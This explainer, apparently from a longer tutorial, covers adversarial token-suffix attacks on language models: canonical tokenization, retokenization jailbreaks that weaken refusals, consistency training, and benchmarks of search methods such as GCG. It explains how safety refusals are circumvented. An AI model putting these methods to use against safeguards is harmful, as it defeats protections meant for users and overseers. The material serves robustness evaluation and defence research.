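The tokenizer's vocabulary has six tokens: a, b, c, ab, bc and abc. To encode the string "abc", the tokenizer starts with [a][b][c]. The first merge gives [ab][c]. The second has no effect, because no separate b remains. The third gives [abc].

Four token sequences decode to "abc": [abc], [ab][c], [a][bc] and [a][b][c]. Decoding joins the characters of the tokens, so all four give the same string, but the tokenizer encodes that string only as [abc]. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls [abc] canonical and the other three sequences noncanonical.

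The number of token sequences that decode to a given string grows quickly with the string's length. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary. If every substring were in the vocabulary, there would be 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sequences, or 4 for three characters and 524,288 for 20. Real vocabularies lack most long substrings, but Vieira and colleagues still find hundreds of sequences for "Hello, world".

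The canonical sequence is not always the shortest or the one with the longest tokens at the start. In GPT-2's vocabulary, [Th][ing] spells "Thing", but the tokenizer produces [T][hing] because the merge that creates "hing" comes earlier in the merge list than the one that creates "Th". For the made-up word "Thinging", re-encoding turns two tokens, [Th][inging], into three, [T][hing][ing].

### What the round trip changes

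A token sequence is canonical exactly when decoding it and re-encoding the resulting text returns the same sequence. Vieira and colleagues call this the round-trip test.

Suppose a search with the invented tokenizer returns [ab][c], with a loss of 3. The attacker sends "abc", and the model receives [abc], whose loss might be 0.5. The input is also one token shorter, so every later token shifts one position earlier. No text produces [ab][c], so the loss of 3 is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss over texts. Certificates remain valid for texts, because an upper bound that holds for every token sequence up to some length also holds for the canonical ones.

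In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) measured how much the loss depends on the tokenization. They took 20 ordinary sentences and split one token at a time into two, at each of 526 possible places. After each split, they recorded the change in the negative log probability that the open model OLMo 2 7B gave to a fixed continuation. The median change was +0.11, which makes the continuation about 10% less likely, and 39% of the splits made it more likely. The largest change, +4.02, came from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence about a canyon, and made the continuation about 56 times less likely. Most round trips would therefore change the loss only a little. But a search selects for extreme losses, so it may well favour the rare tokenizations with a large effect.

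Most long token sequences also fail the test. With the invented tokenizer, only four of the 36 possible pairs fail: [a][b], [b][c], [a][bc] and [ab][c]. But a longer sequence passes only if every neighbouring pair passes, so only 9% of 20-token sequences do. Vieira and colleagues note that the canonical share falls exponentially with length for real tokenizers too. The 10¹⁰² suffixes counted in the first section therefore include a great many that a tokenizer cannot produce from any text.

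### Boundaries, special tokens and normalization

A suffix that stays the same when re-encoded on its own can still change when it follows a prompt. If the prompt ends in [a] and the suffix is [bc], each part is canonical, but the joined text contains "abc", which the tokenizer encodes as the single token [abc], replacing both original tokens. The same can happen where the suffix meets the chat template, the fixed text that marks the beginning and end of each turn.

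In the running example, the losses of o, p and q are correct only if each token reaches the model unchanged. If re-encoding merged the text of q with the token before it, the model would receive a different sequence, and the loss of that sequence could be above 0. The maximum over the three texts would then differ from the maximum over the three tokens.

Earlier attack programs tested only whether the suffix survived re-encoding. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for measuring the robustness of language models, encodes the whole conversation at once and tests the full sequence. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates in total, this caught 2% more unreachable sequences than existing filters, and in some cases 15% of the candidates that had passed those filters were unreachable. The extra failures affected 94% of the runs, but a run had 250 candidates on average and presumably counted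 as affected after a single failure.

The stricter test, combined with fixes for misplaced spaces and end-of-turn markers, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. A stricter test can help an attack because the search then optimizes the sequence the model actually receives. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the test from that of the other fixes, so the test may have contributed little.

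Control tokens, which chat models use to mark turns, cause a different failure. Many services encode text that spells out a control token as ordinary tokens, so their users cannot send a suffix that contains the control token itself. *Claudini* therefore removes control tokens from the search when the target is a model that screens messages. In its random-string test, the target strings contain no control tokens and survive re-encoding, but the suffix search is not restricted in either way. Comparing methods by their losses in that test is still fair because they all search the same set, but some of the losses may belong to suffixes that no text produces.

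Normalization changes the text before the tokenizer applies any merges. A program may convert capitals to lower case, trim spaces at the ends of a message, or replace a letter and a separate accent with a single accented character. Decoding then doesn't recover the text the user sent. For example, a suffix that depends on a leading space can lose it. A reliable test must start from the text the attacker would send and run every step the service runs.

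### Filtering, re-encoding and searching over strings

The usual remedy is to filter out candidates that fail the round-trip test. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG does this unless every candidate fails, in which case it keeps them all. The search can therefore still move to a sequence that no text produces, so the final result needs its own check.

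Filtering shrinks the batch. In the earlier example, a batch of 512 shortlisted swaps had a 99.4% chance of containing an improvement. If half of the swaps fail the test, regardless of whether they are improvements, the chance falls to 92.4%. The program can draw more swaps to replace them, since encoding a short text takes far less computation than running the model on it.

A filter can also keep a search from reaching a better text. With the invented tokenizer, [b][b] and [a][c] are both canonical. A search that changes one token at a time can get from the first to the second in two steps only through [a][b], which becomes [ab], or [b][c], which becomes [bc], and the filter rejects both. The search can still take a longer route through [c][b] and then [c][c], but only if it accepts those texts, which may have worse losses.

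Filtering is more efficient when a search builds the suffix from left to right. Vieira and colleagues prove that, with byte-pair encoding, every prefix of a canonical sequence is also canonical. The search can therefore drop a partial suffix as soon as it fails the test, because no continuation can make it canonical.

A program can decode a noncanonical candidate, encode the text again and compute the loss of the result instead of rejecting the candidate. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) does this for searches through an OpenAI interface that accepts lists of token numbers. The paper reports in passing, without a controlled comparison, that this had no noticeable effect on the success rate. The attack also uses a second model with a different tokenizer to estimate the loss, so it encodes each text separately for that model.

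Re-encoding ensures that every measured loss belongs to an actual text, but the gradient-based score may then be for a different token sequence from the one evaluated. Suppose the current suffix is [c][c] and the gradient favours replacing the first token with [ab]. The proposal [ab][c] is re-encoded as [abc], which changes both tokens and shortens the suffix by one, whereas the first-order score estimated the effect of replacing only the first token. The program also has to handle suffixes of varying length, and several proposals may turn out to be the same text.

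A third option is to search over strings by editing characters or words and encoding each new text in full. Word-substitution attacks usually work this way. Every candidate is then reachable, apart from the effects of normalization. A 60-character suffix drawn from 95 printable characters has 5,640 single-character substitutions, far fewer than the 2.6 million single-token swaps of a 20-token suffix.

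The gradient is less useful when the search edits characters, because one edit can change several tokens. For example, changing the b in "abc" to an a turns [abc] into [a][a][c]. The search therefore has to rely more on exact evaluation. It also moves in smaller steps, so replacing one word with another may require several edits, with misspellings in between.

Methods that mix tokens can't apply the test during the relaxed search, because a soft token doesn't decode to text. They can test only the rounded sequence.

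### Searching over the tokenizations of one text

A search can also keep the text fixed and vary only its tokenization. This is easy if each token contributes a fixed amount to the loss. Dynamic programming can then find the best tokenization of each prefix of the string by adding one token to the best tokenization of a shorter prefix. For a 20-character string, it needs the contributions of at most 210 substrings, while exhaustive search would evaluate up to 524,288 token sequences.

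In a language model, a token's effect depends on the other tokens, so the shortcut fails. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, prove a hardness result for a related problem, in which a company charges by the token for a model's output. If the model writes "Damascus" as [Dam][ascus], the company could report [Da][ma][s][cus] and charge for four tokens instead of two. If the company must also publish the model's next-token probabilities, a reported sequence is plausible only if the model could have drawn each of its tokens. With top-p sampling, the model draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

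Finding the longest plausible tokenization is NP-hard. The proof starts from the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether a route along the one-way links of a network can visit every node exactly once. For a network with n nodes, the construction is:

1. The only character is a. The token for node j consists of j copies of it.
2. The output string has 1 + 2 + … + n copies of a. One extra token spells the whole string.
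3. After the token for some node, the model allows only tokens for nodes that have a link from that node and that the sequence has not used yet.

With three nodes, the string is "aaaaaa". If links lead from node 2 to node 1 and from node 1 to node 3, then [aa][a][aaa] is a plausible tokenization with three tokens. Any plausible tokenization without the extra token "aaaaaa" must use three different tokens, since only 1 + 2 + 3 makes 6 without repeats, and their order must follow the links. If no Hamiltonian path exists, the extra token alone is the only plausible tokenization. An efficient method for finding the longest plausible tokenization would therefore solve the Hamiltonian path problem.

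Artola Velasco and colleagues extend the proof to two other definitions of plausibility. One requires each token to be among the k most likely, and the other sets a minimum probability for the whole sequence.

The same string can be used to show that an adversarial version is hard in general. If the loss is 1 when the tokens trace a Hamiltonian path and 0 otherwise, finding the tokenization with the highest loss also solves the Hamiltonian path problem. Like the earlier hardness proofs, this one relies on a specially built model.

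For trained models, a heuristic often finds a longer plausible tokenization, though not necessarily the longest. It repeatedly splits the token with the highest index into two, then checks once whether the final sequence is plausible. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and fairly random sampling, a company could charge for up to 11.2% more tokens when p was 0.99, but only 0.28% more when p was 0.90.

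Diminishing returns aren't guaranteed in a greedy search over tokenizations. Wolf and colleagues split tokens in 16 sentences in random order, up to 20 times per sentence. In every sentence, the average loss on the continuation rose with the number of splits. Later splits raised the loss more than earlier ones in nine sentences and less in four, with no clear trend in the other three.

Noncanonical encodings of the same text can also change whether a safety-trained model refuses a request. To exploit this, an attacker must be able to choose the token IDs, which is possible when running an open-weight model and through some online interfaces. A service can prevent this by accepting only text and encoding it itself, because the tokenizer turns each string into one canonical sequence. An interface that has to accept token IDs can decode and re-encode them, which has the same effect because all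 tokenizations of a text decode to the same string. This does not reduce accuracy, but attackers can still change the text itself.

### Training models to treat tokenizations alike

Models can often read noncanonical text even though their training data contains only canonical sequences, probably because they have seen many of the same word fragments in other words. Wolf and colleagues studied why their refusals are less stable than their understanding. They trained two simple linear classifiers on OLMo's internal vector at the end of the prompt, using only canonical text. One separates harmful from harmless requests, and the other identifies a harmful request's topic. They then applied both to 63 harmful requests:

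| Tokenization | Recognized as harmful | Topic identified |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76% |
| Random, with as many tokens as the adversarial one | 60% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 32% | 59% |

Guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time. Random retokenization weakened both signals, but the adversarial search further weakened only the one connected with refusal. When Wolf and colleagues added the missing direction back to the internal vectors, the model refused 79% of the requests on which the attack had worked. Adding a random direction of the same size restored no refusals. This is good evidence that the refusal mechanism still works but doesn't receive its usual signal. Adding the missing direction is not a practical defence, because in an earlier run it made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests.

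They propose training the model to respond alike to all tokenizations of a prompt. A theorem explains why the training should vary the tokenization of the prompt and not that of the answer. If the answer's tokenization is random, the model has to predict the random cuts as well as the text, so

```
average loss on the tokens  ≥  average loss on the text  +  entropy of the random tokenization
```

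Suppose the answer is always "abc" and its four tokenizations are equally likely. Even a model that predicts the text perfectly then has an average loss of at least ln 4, or about 1.39. Randomly tokenizing the prompt does not raise the lowest achievable loss, because every version decodes to the same text and so contains the same information about the answer.

Their experiments are consistent with the first part. Models trained on heavily retokenized answers generated text in which 42% to 92% of the tokens departed from the canonical sequence. When only the prompts' tokenization varied, the rate stayed below 0.1%.

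Consistency training starts with two copies of the model and freezes one. The frozen copy receives the canonical prompt, while the other receives both that prompt and eight random tokenizations of it. Training penalizes any difference from the frozen copy. One version compares the two copies' next-token probabilities along a reply, and another compares their internal vectors at the end of the prompt. Neither version needs labelled answers.

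Each update uses the canonical prompt and the two random tokenizations with the largest differences, which is a crude inner maximization. Using all eight equally instead did not detectably change robustness. Training on varied tokenizations therefore seems to matter more than finding the worst ones, at least with so few samples.

On OLMo, the version that compares probabilities cut the success rate of an adversarial search over tokenizations from 40% to 2%. The rate fell only to 16.5% when the random tokenizations were close to the canonical ones, and only to 31.5% when the training prompts were all harmless. Extra tokenizations were a poor substitute for new prompts. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using an eighth as many prompts and eight times as many tokenizations of each raised the attack's success rate from 2.2% to 20.6%.

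The training reduced accuracy on standard tests, often by a lot on the two smaller models. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Model | What the training compares | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Probabilities | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Internal vectors | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probabilities | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
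| Llama 3.2 3B | Internal vectors | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Probabilities | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Internal vectors | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

These drops in score don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the lowest loss any model could reach, not the effect of a short training run on a particular model. On OLMo, much of the drop may come from fine-tuning in general, since a control run that trained the model on its own replies to canonical prompts lowered its scores on the same tests by 2.0, 4.2 and 6.7 points. Wolf and colleagues report no such control for the two smaller models. A third version, which also compares internal vectors along the reply, did less damage to those models. Their scores fell by at most 1.1 points in general knowledge and 7.7 in mathematics, but still by more than 13 in following instructions.

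Protection against retokenization doesn't reliably extend to searches that change the text. Against BEAST, an attack that appends a 40-token suffix, the version that compares probabilities lowered the success rate on Llama from 41% to 22.5% but raised it on OLMo from 65.5% to 81.6% and on Gemma from 46.5% to 73.5%. The version that compares internal vectors at the end of the prompt appeared to lower the rate on all three models. But on Gemma, 41% of that version's replies under attack were degenerate text, such as a single repeated token. Wolf and colleagues count these replies as failed attacks, which gives a success rate of 24.5%. The automatic judge had rated many of them unsafe, which gave an original rate of 64%.

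## Measuring the distance from the true maximum

An attack's success rate can drop, as several did in the previous section, because the search is weaker or because the model is more robust. To tell which, we need to know the best answer, or at least a good one, from a source other than the attack.

In the three-token example, we can evaluate every token. If a search returns q, with a loss of −0.5, enumeration shows that it fell 0.5 short of the maximum at o. When there are too many texts to enumerate, we can test the search on a problem built around a known, or planted, solution. We can also use a certificate to bracket the maximum. In the example, q's loss and the linear bound of 2 computed earlier place the maximum between −0.5 and 2. Certificates for ordinarily trained models are usually too loose to give a narrow range, so most of the evidence comes from enumeration and planted solutions.

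### Enumerating every variant

Huang and colleagues could run their classifiers on every allowed variant because the texts were short and the attacker could make few changes. Their single-sentence film reviews show how far HotFlip, which relies on gradient estimates, fell short:

| Allowed changes | Most variants per sentence | Training | Accuracy under HotFlip | True worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
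| Up to three synonyms | 5,136 | Ordinary | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Up to three synonyms | 5,136 | Against HotFlip | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Up to three typing errors | 1,436,026 | Ordinary | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Up to three typing errors | 1,436,026 | Against HotFlip | 74.9% | 25.8% |

HotFlip was nearly exact in the small space but badly wrong in the large one. The number of variants can't be the only cause, because on news articles with two typing errors and up to 260,282 variants, HotFlip overstated the accuracy of the network trained against it by only four points.

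HotFlip missed some very simple attacks. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" reversed a verdict. Each sentence in the collection had at most about 200 variants with a single typing error, so evaluating every variant exactly would have found this attack almost at once.

Enumeration soon becomes infeasible. Huang and colleagues had to stop at three typing errors for film reviews and two for news articles, and there are far too many possible 20-token suffixes to enumerate.

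### Planting a solution

A planted solution can test an attack on a much larger problem. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for image classifiers:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Sample some images well inside the allowed set around a test image, and others on its boundary.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly.
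4. Run the attack on the modified network, starting from the test image, which belongs to the inner group.

Every sampled boundary image is now a successful attack, so a search that finds none has failed. The control is to try about as many random images as the attack evaluates. If those also succeed, the test is too easy to be informative.

They applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the planted solutions may be easier to find than the real ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a simpler version of the same check, in which evaluators build a deliberately broken model and confirm that the attack succeeds on it.

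For token searches, the hidden sequences that Skapars and colleagues asked SODA to recover were planted solutions too.

### A brute-force test from 2023

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used brute force to produce the known solutions. They had used GBDA and ARCA, a HotFlip-style token-swap search, to try to make the chat model Vicuna write chosen offensive words. Neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time, and they wanted to know whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak.

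They tested GPT-2 on harmless text, taking the beginning of a Wikipedia passage and recording the model's next token after putting a different token sequence in front of the passage, up to a million times. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", it is likely to write a closing bracket. They then chose as the target a token that had appeared about once in a million tries. Brute force had therefore already shown that a solution existed. The attack had to find that sequence or any other that produced the target.

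Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of tests, in which the attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens. They also let the attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed. The table gives the share of tests that each attack passed, where brute force passes all of them:

| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
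| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

These rates would look even worse if the attacks had used a lot of computation. A typical GCG run makes 256,000 exact evaluations. If one random sequence in a million works, that many random tries would pass about 23% of the tests. The comparison doesn't hold the number of evaluations equal, so it shows that the attacks missed existing solutions but not that they were inefficient.

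Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would succeed on chat models. GCG appeared a month later, and in Geisler and colleagues' tests it prevented Vicuna's refusals on 83% of requests. The tasks differ, but weak search probably caused at least part of the earlier failure.

### Equal compute on random targets

The broadest test of current methods is *Claudini*, from March 2026. It compared 33 published methods on the same task of finding a 15-token suffix that makes a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The prompt contained only the suffix and the chat template. With random targets, a method can't rely on phrases the model already tends to say.

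Each run could use 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 10¹⁷ operations are enough for roughly 286,000 passes with 25 tokens and 7 billion parameters. GCG with 512 candidates per step can make about 550 steps, while a relaxed method that needs only one gradient per step can make about 95,000. ADC runs 16 starting points in parallel by default, which leaves about 6,000 steps for each.

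The search minimizes the loss, so lower numbers are better:

| Method | Average | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 5.04 | 1.78 |
| PGD | 4.44 | 7.12 | 3.54 | 3.64 | 6.04 | 1.88 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 8.62 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 4.25 | 0.27 |
| GBDA | 11.01 | 11.17 | 12.15 | 11.31 | 13.36 | 7.08 |
| PEZ | 11.21 | 11.98 | 10.86 | 12.45 | 17.12 | 3.66 |
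| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.55 | 1.68 |
| ADC, tuned | 6.03 | 5.24 | 10.89 | 5.74 | 7.02 | 1.27 |
| Best agent-designed | 1.85 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 2.33 | 1.41 |

The printed definition sums the losses of the ten target tokens, but the pseudocode averages them, and only an average fits figures of this size. GCG's loss of 4.43 therefore means that a target token typically had a probability of about 1.2%, compared with about 16% for the best agent-designed method. A model that gave every token in the Llama 3 vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 11.8, so GBDA and PEZ did only slightly better than that on average.

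The average losses of GCG, PGD and ADC are too close to show which method is best. They differ by 0.04, while the losses on a single model typically have a standard deviation of 1 to 3.

### A much better suffix existed

The suffix is five tokens longer than the ten-token target, so it can contain the whole target and still have room for something such as an instruction to repeat it. *Claudini* used AI agents to design search methods, and one of them, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, noticed this within eight attempts. It started the search from a suffix that already contained the target. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this gave a loss of 0.04 on targets the agent had not seen. *Claudini* leaves this variant out of its main comparison because it improves the starting point rather than the search.

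Because the loss can't be negative, this result puts the lowest achievable average on this model between 0 and 0.04. GCG's average of 7.62 was therefore about 7.6 above the minimum. A target token typically had a probability of 0.05% with GCG's suffix and 96% with the better one.

For the other four models, we have only the best result of any search, which may be far from the optimum. The lowest losses reported for those four models and the 0.04 for Qwen average 1.22. GCG's average loss over the five models was therefore at least 3.2 above the optimum, and possibly as much as 4.4 above it.

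Copying is an unusual solution that a search from random tokens would have trouble finding. Most of the target has to be in place, in the right order, before the model can repeat it, so the first few correct tokens may bring no improvement. This resembles the case of two changes that only work together, but with around ten. Even so, the best agent-designed method reached 0.27 on the same model without starting from the target, so a search with the same budget could find a good suffix.

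### Differences between models

GCG's loss ranged from 1.78 on Gemma 2 2B to 7.62 on Qwen. Part of the difference comes from the budget, which fixes the number of operations rather than steps, so a model with 2 billion parameters gets about 3.5 times as many forward passes as one with 7 billion. But this difference in size can't explain why Qwen was so much harder than Llama 2, which is about as large.

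The ranking of the methods also changes from model to model. ADC easily beat GCG on Gemma 2 2B but lost to it on Qwen and Llama 2. The best agent-designed method was far ahead on Qwen and Llama 3, but it did slightly worse than GCG with default settings on Llama 2, even though Llama 2 was one of the three models used to develop it. A ranking on one model is therefore weak evidence of the ranking on another.

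### Tuning and agent-designed methods

*Claudini* also tuned the 25 best methods automatically, with 100 trials each on Qwen. Tuning lowered GCG's average from 4.43 to 3.26. That is as low as the average for TAO-Attack with default settings, which was the second lowest among the untuned methods. Much of the apparent progress since GCG may therefore be no larger than the gain from tuning GCG. *Claudini* recommends comparing new methods with tuned versions of the old ones.

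Settings tuned on one model can worsen results on others. ADC improved from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen but got worse on all four other models, and its average rose from 4.47 to 6.03.

The agents, most of them based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had the code and results of the published methods and proposed about 100 new versions, one after another. Two of these, both built on ADC, tied for the lowest average. A closely related version with an average of 2.14 runs six starting points in parallel instead of 16, so each gets nearly three times as many steps. It also shrinks the part of the gradient that passes through the model's normalization layers. An agent based on a different model, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same algorithm with other settings. *Claudini* describes the agents' work as recombining and tuning known ideas, with little that was fundamentally new. The published methods therefore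 fell short not only because the problem is hard, but also because nobody had combined and tuned them well.

### How far the ranking carries over

*Claudini* removes every part of the methods that is specific to attacks on safety training, such as automatic judges, fluency penalties and extra weight on the first token of a reply. It warns that a method that ranks poorly here may still be good at its original task. GBDA, for example, was designed for text classifiers. One version of GCG normally learns from a judge's ratings of whole replies. *Claudini* instead rewarded it for matching target tokens, and its average loss was about 16. With random targets, that reward is presumably almost always zero, so the method had almost nothing to learn from.

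Removed components don't explain every reversal. Li and colleagues found that Faster-GCG reached a lower loss than GCG on Llama 2 with ordinary target phrases. *Claudini* classes Faster-GCG as having no safety-specific parts, but reports a loss of about 12.4 for it on Llama 2, against 4.15 for GCG. Faster-GCG's default settings may suit only targets to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

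Which search method does best also depends on the budget of model calls. For word substitution, *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared attacks at many budgets. On two collections of reviews, methods that rank the words by importance once and then replace them in that order did better with few calls. Greedy search and beam search, which keeps several candidate texts, did better with more calls. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists uneven budgets, mismatched models and unverified code as common sources of bias in comparisons of gradient-based attacks. *Claudini* avoids the first two, but its ranking holds for one budget and one kind of target.

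Tests with random targets probably also overstate how far the search falls short of the true maximum for more natural goals. Even before any optimization, a model is far more likely to produce a sentence about lemon cake than ten random tokens, and an attacker needs only a suffix that works, not the best one.

### Robustness estimates from a weak search

A weak search overstates the robustness of some models more than others, so it can reverse their ranking and lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. In Huang and colleagues' test with typing errors, the network trained against HotFlip looked slightly more robust than the one trained on interval bounds when both were attacked with HotFlip, but enumeration showed that it was far less robust.

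*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found errors of similar size in tests of 12 defences for language models. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence and given far more computation succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one model that had been tested on a fixed set of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

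A stronger search explains only part of this increase. Some of the original tests used no search, and the new attacks could often use whole passages instead of a short suffix, which enlarges the set of allowed texts. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient-based token search unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text, such as having a language model propose and revise attacks. But on a selection of cases, their automated search of this kind succeeded only 69% of the time, while competition participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

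Running several attacks and keeping the best result for each input gives a better lower bound on the true maximum than any one attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this calculation, and *MIXAT* (2025) applies it to 40 harmful requests. The best single attack on R2D2, a chat model trained against GCG, succeeded on 65% of the requests. Counting every request on which any attack succeeded raises the figure to 77.5%. GCG itself succeeded on none. The successful attacks mostly rephrased the request, so R2D2's training had probably left out such rephrasings, and a stronger search over suffixes might not have helped.

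### Training with a weak inner search

In adversarial training, a weak search also determines what the model learns, because each step lowers the loss on the text the search returns and may leave the true worst case unchanged. In the earlier two-position example, greedy search returns the original text, which has a loss of 0. The model would then train on that text, even though changing both words gives a loss of 3.

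The model may also learn to defeat the search without becoming much more robust. With typing errors, training against HotFlip raised accuracy under HotFlip by 38 points but true worst-case accuracy by only 15.5. Evaluating a model with the same attack used in its training is therefore especially likely to overstate its robustness.

A search also finds weaker attacks if it runs on an outdated version of the model. *MIXAT* trains on rephrased requests and adds small continuous changes to their embeddings. In its experiments, generating all the training attacks on the original model instead of the current one raised the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr 7B, and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3 8B.

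Even a brief discrete search during training can make a model harder to attack. In another version, a tenth of the training examples came from GCG runs of 100 steps, a fifth of the usual number. GCG's success rate in the final test fell from 12.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr and from 22.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3. But training Zephyr took 16 hours instead of about two on the same kind of hardware.

The test attack was again GCG, this time with 500 steps, so part of this drop may come from the kind of overfitting that Huang and colleagues found by enumeration. The success rate of all attacks combined also fell, from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr and from 25% to 15% on Llama 3, which suggests some real gain. But the test used 40 requests, so the change on Zephyr amounts to only three of them, and nobody knows how many successful suffixes the 500-step search missed.
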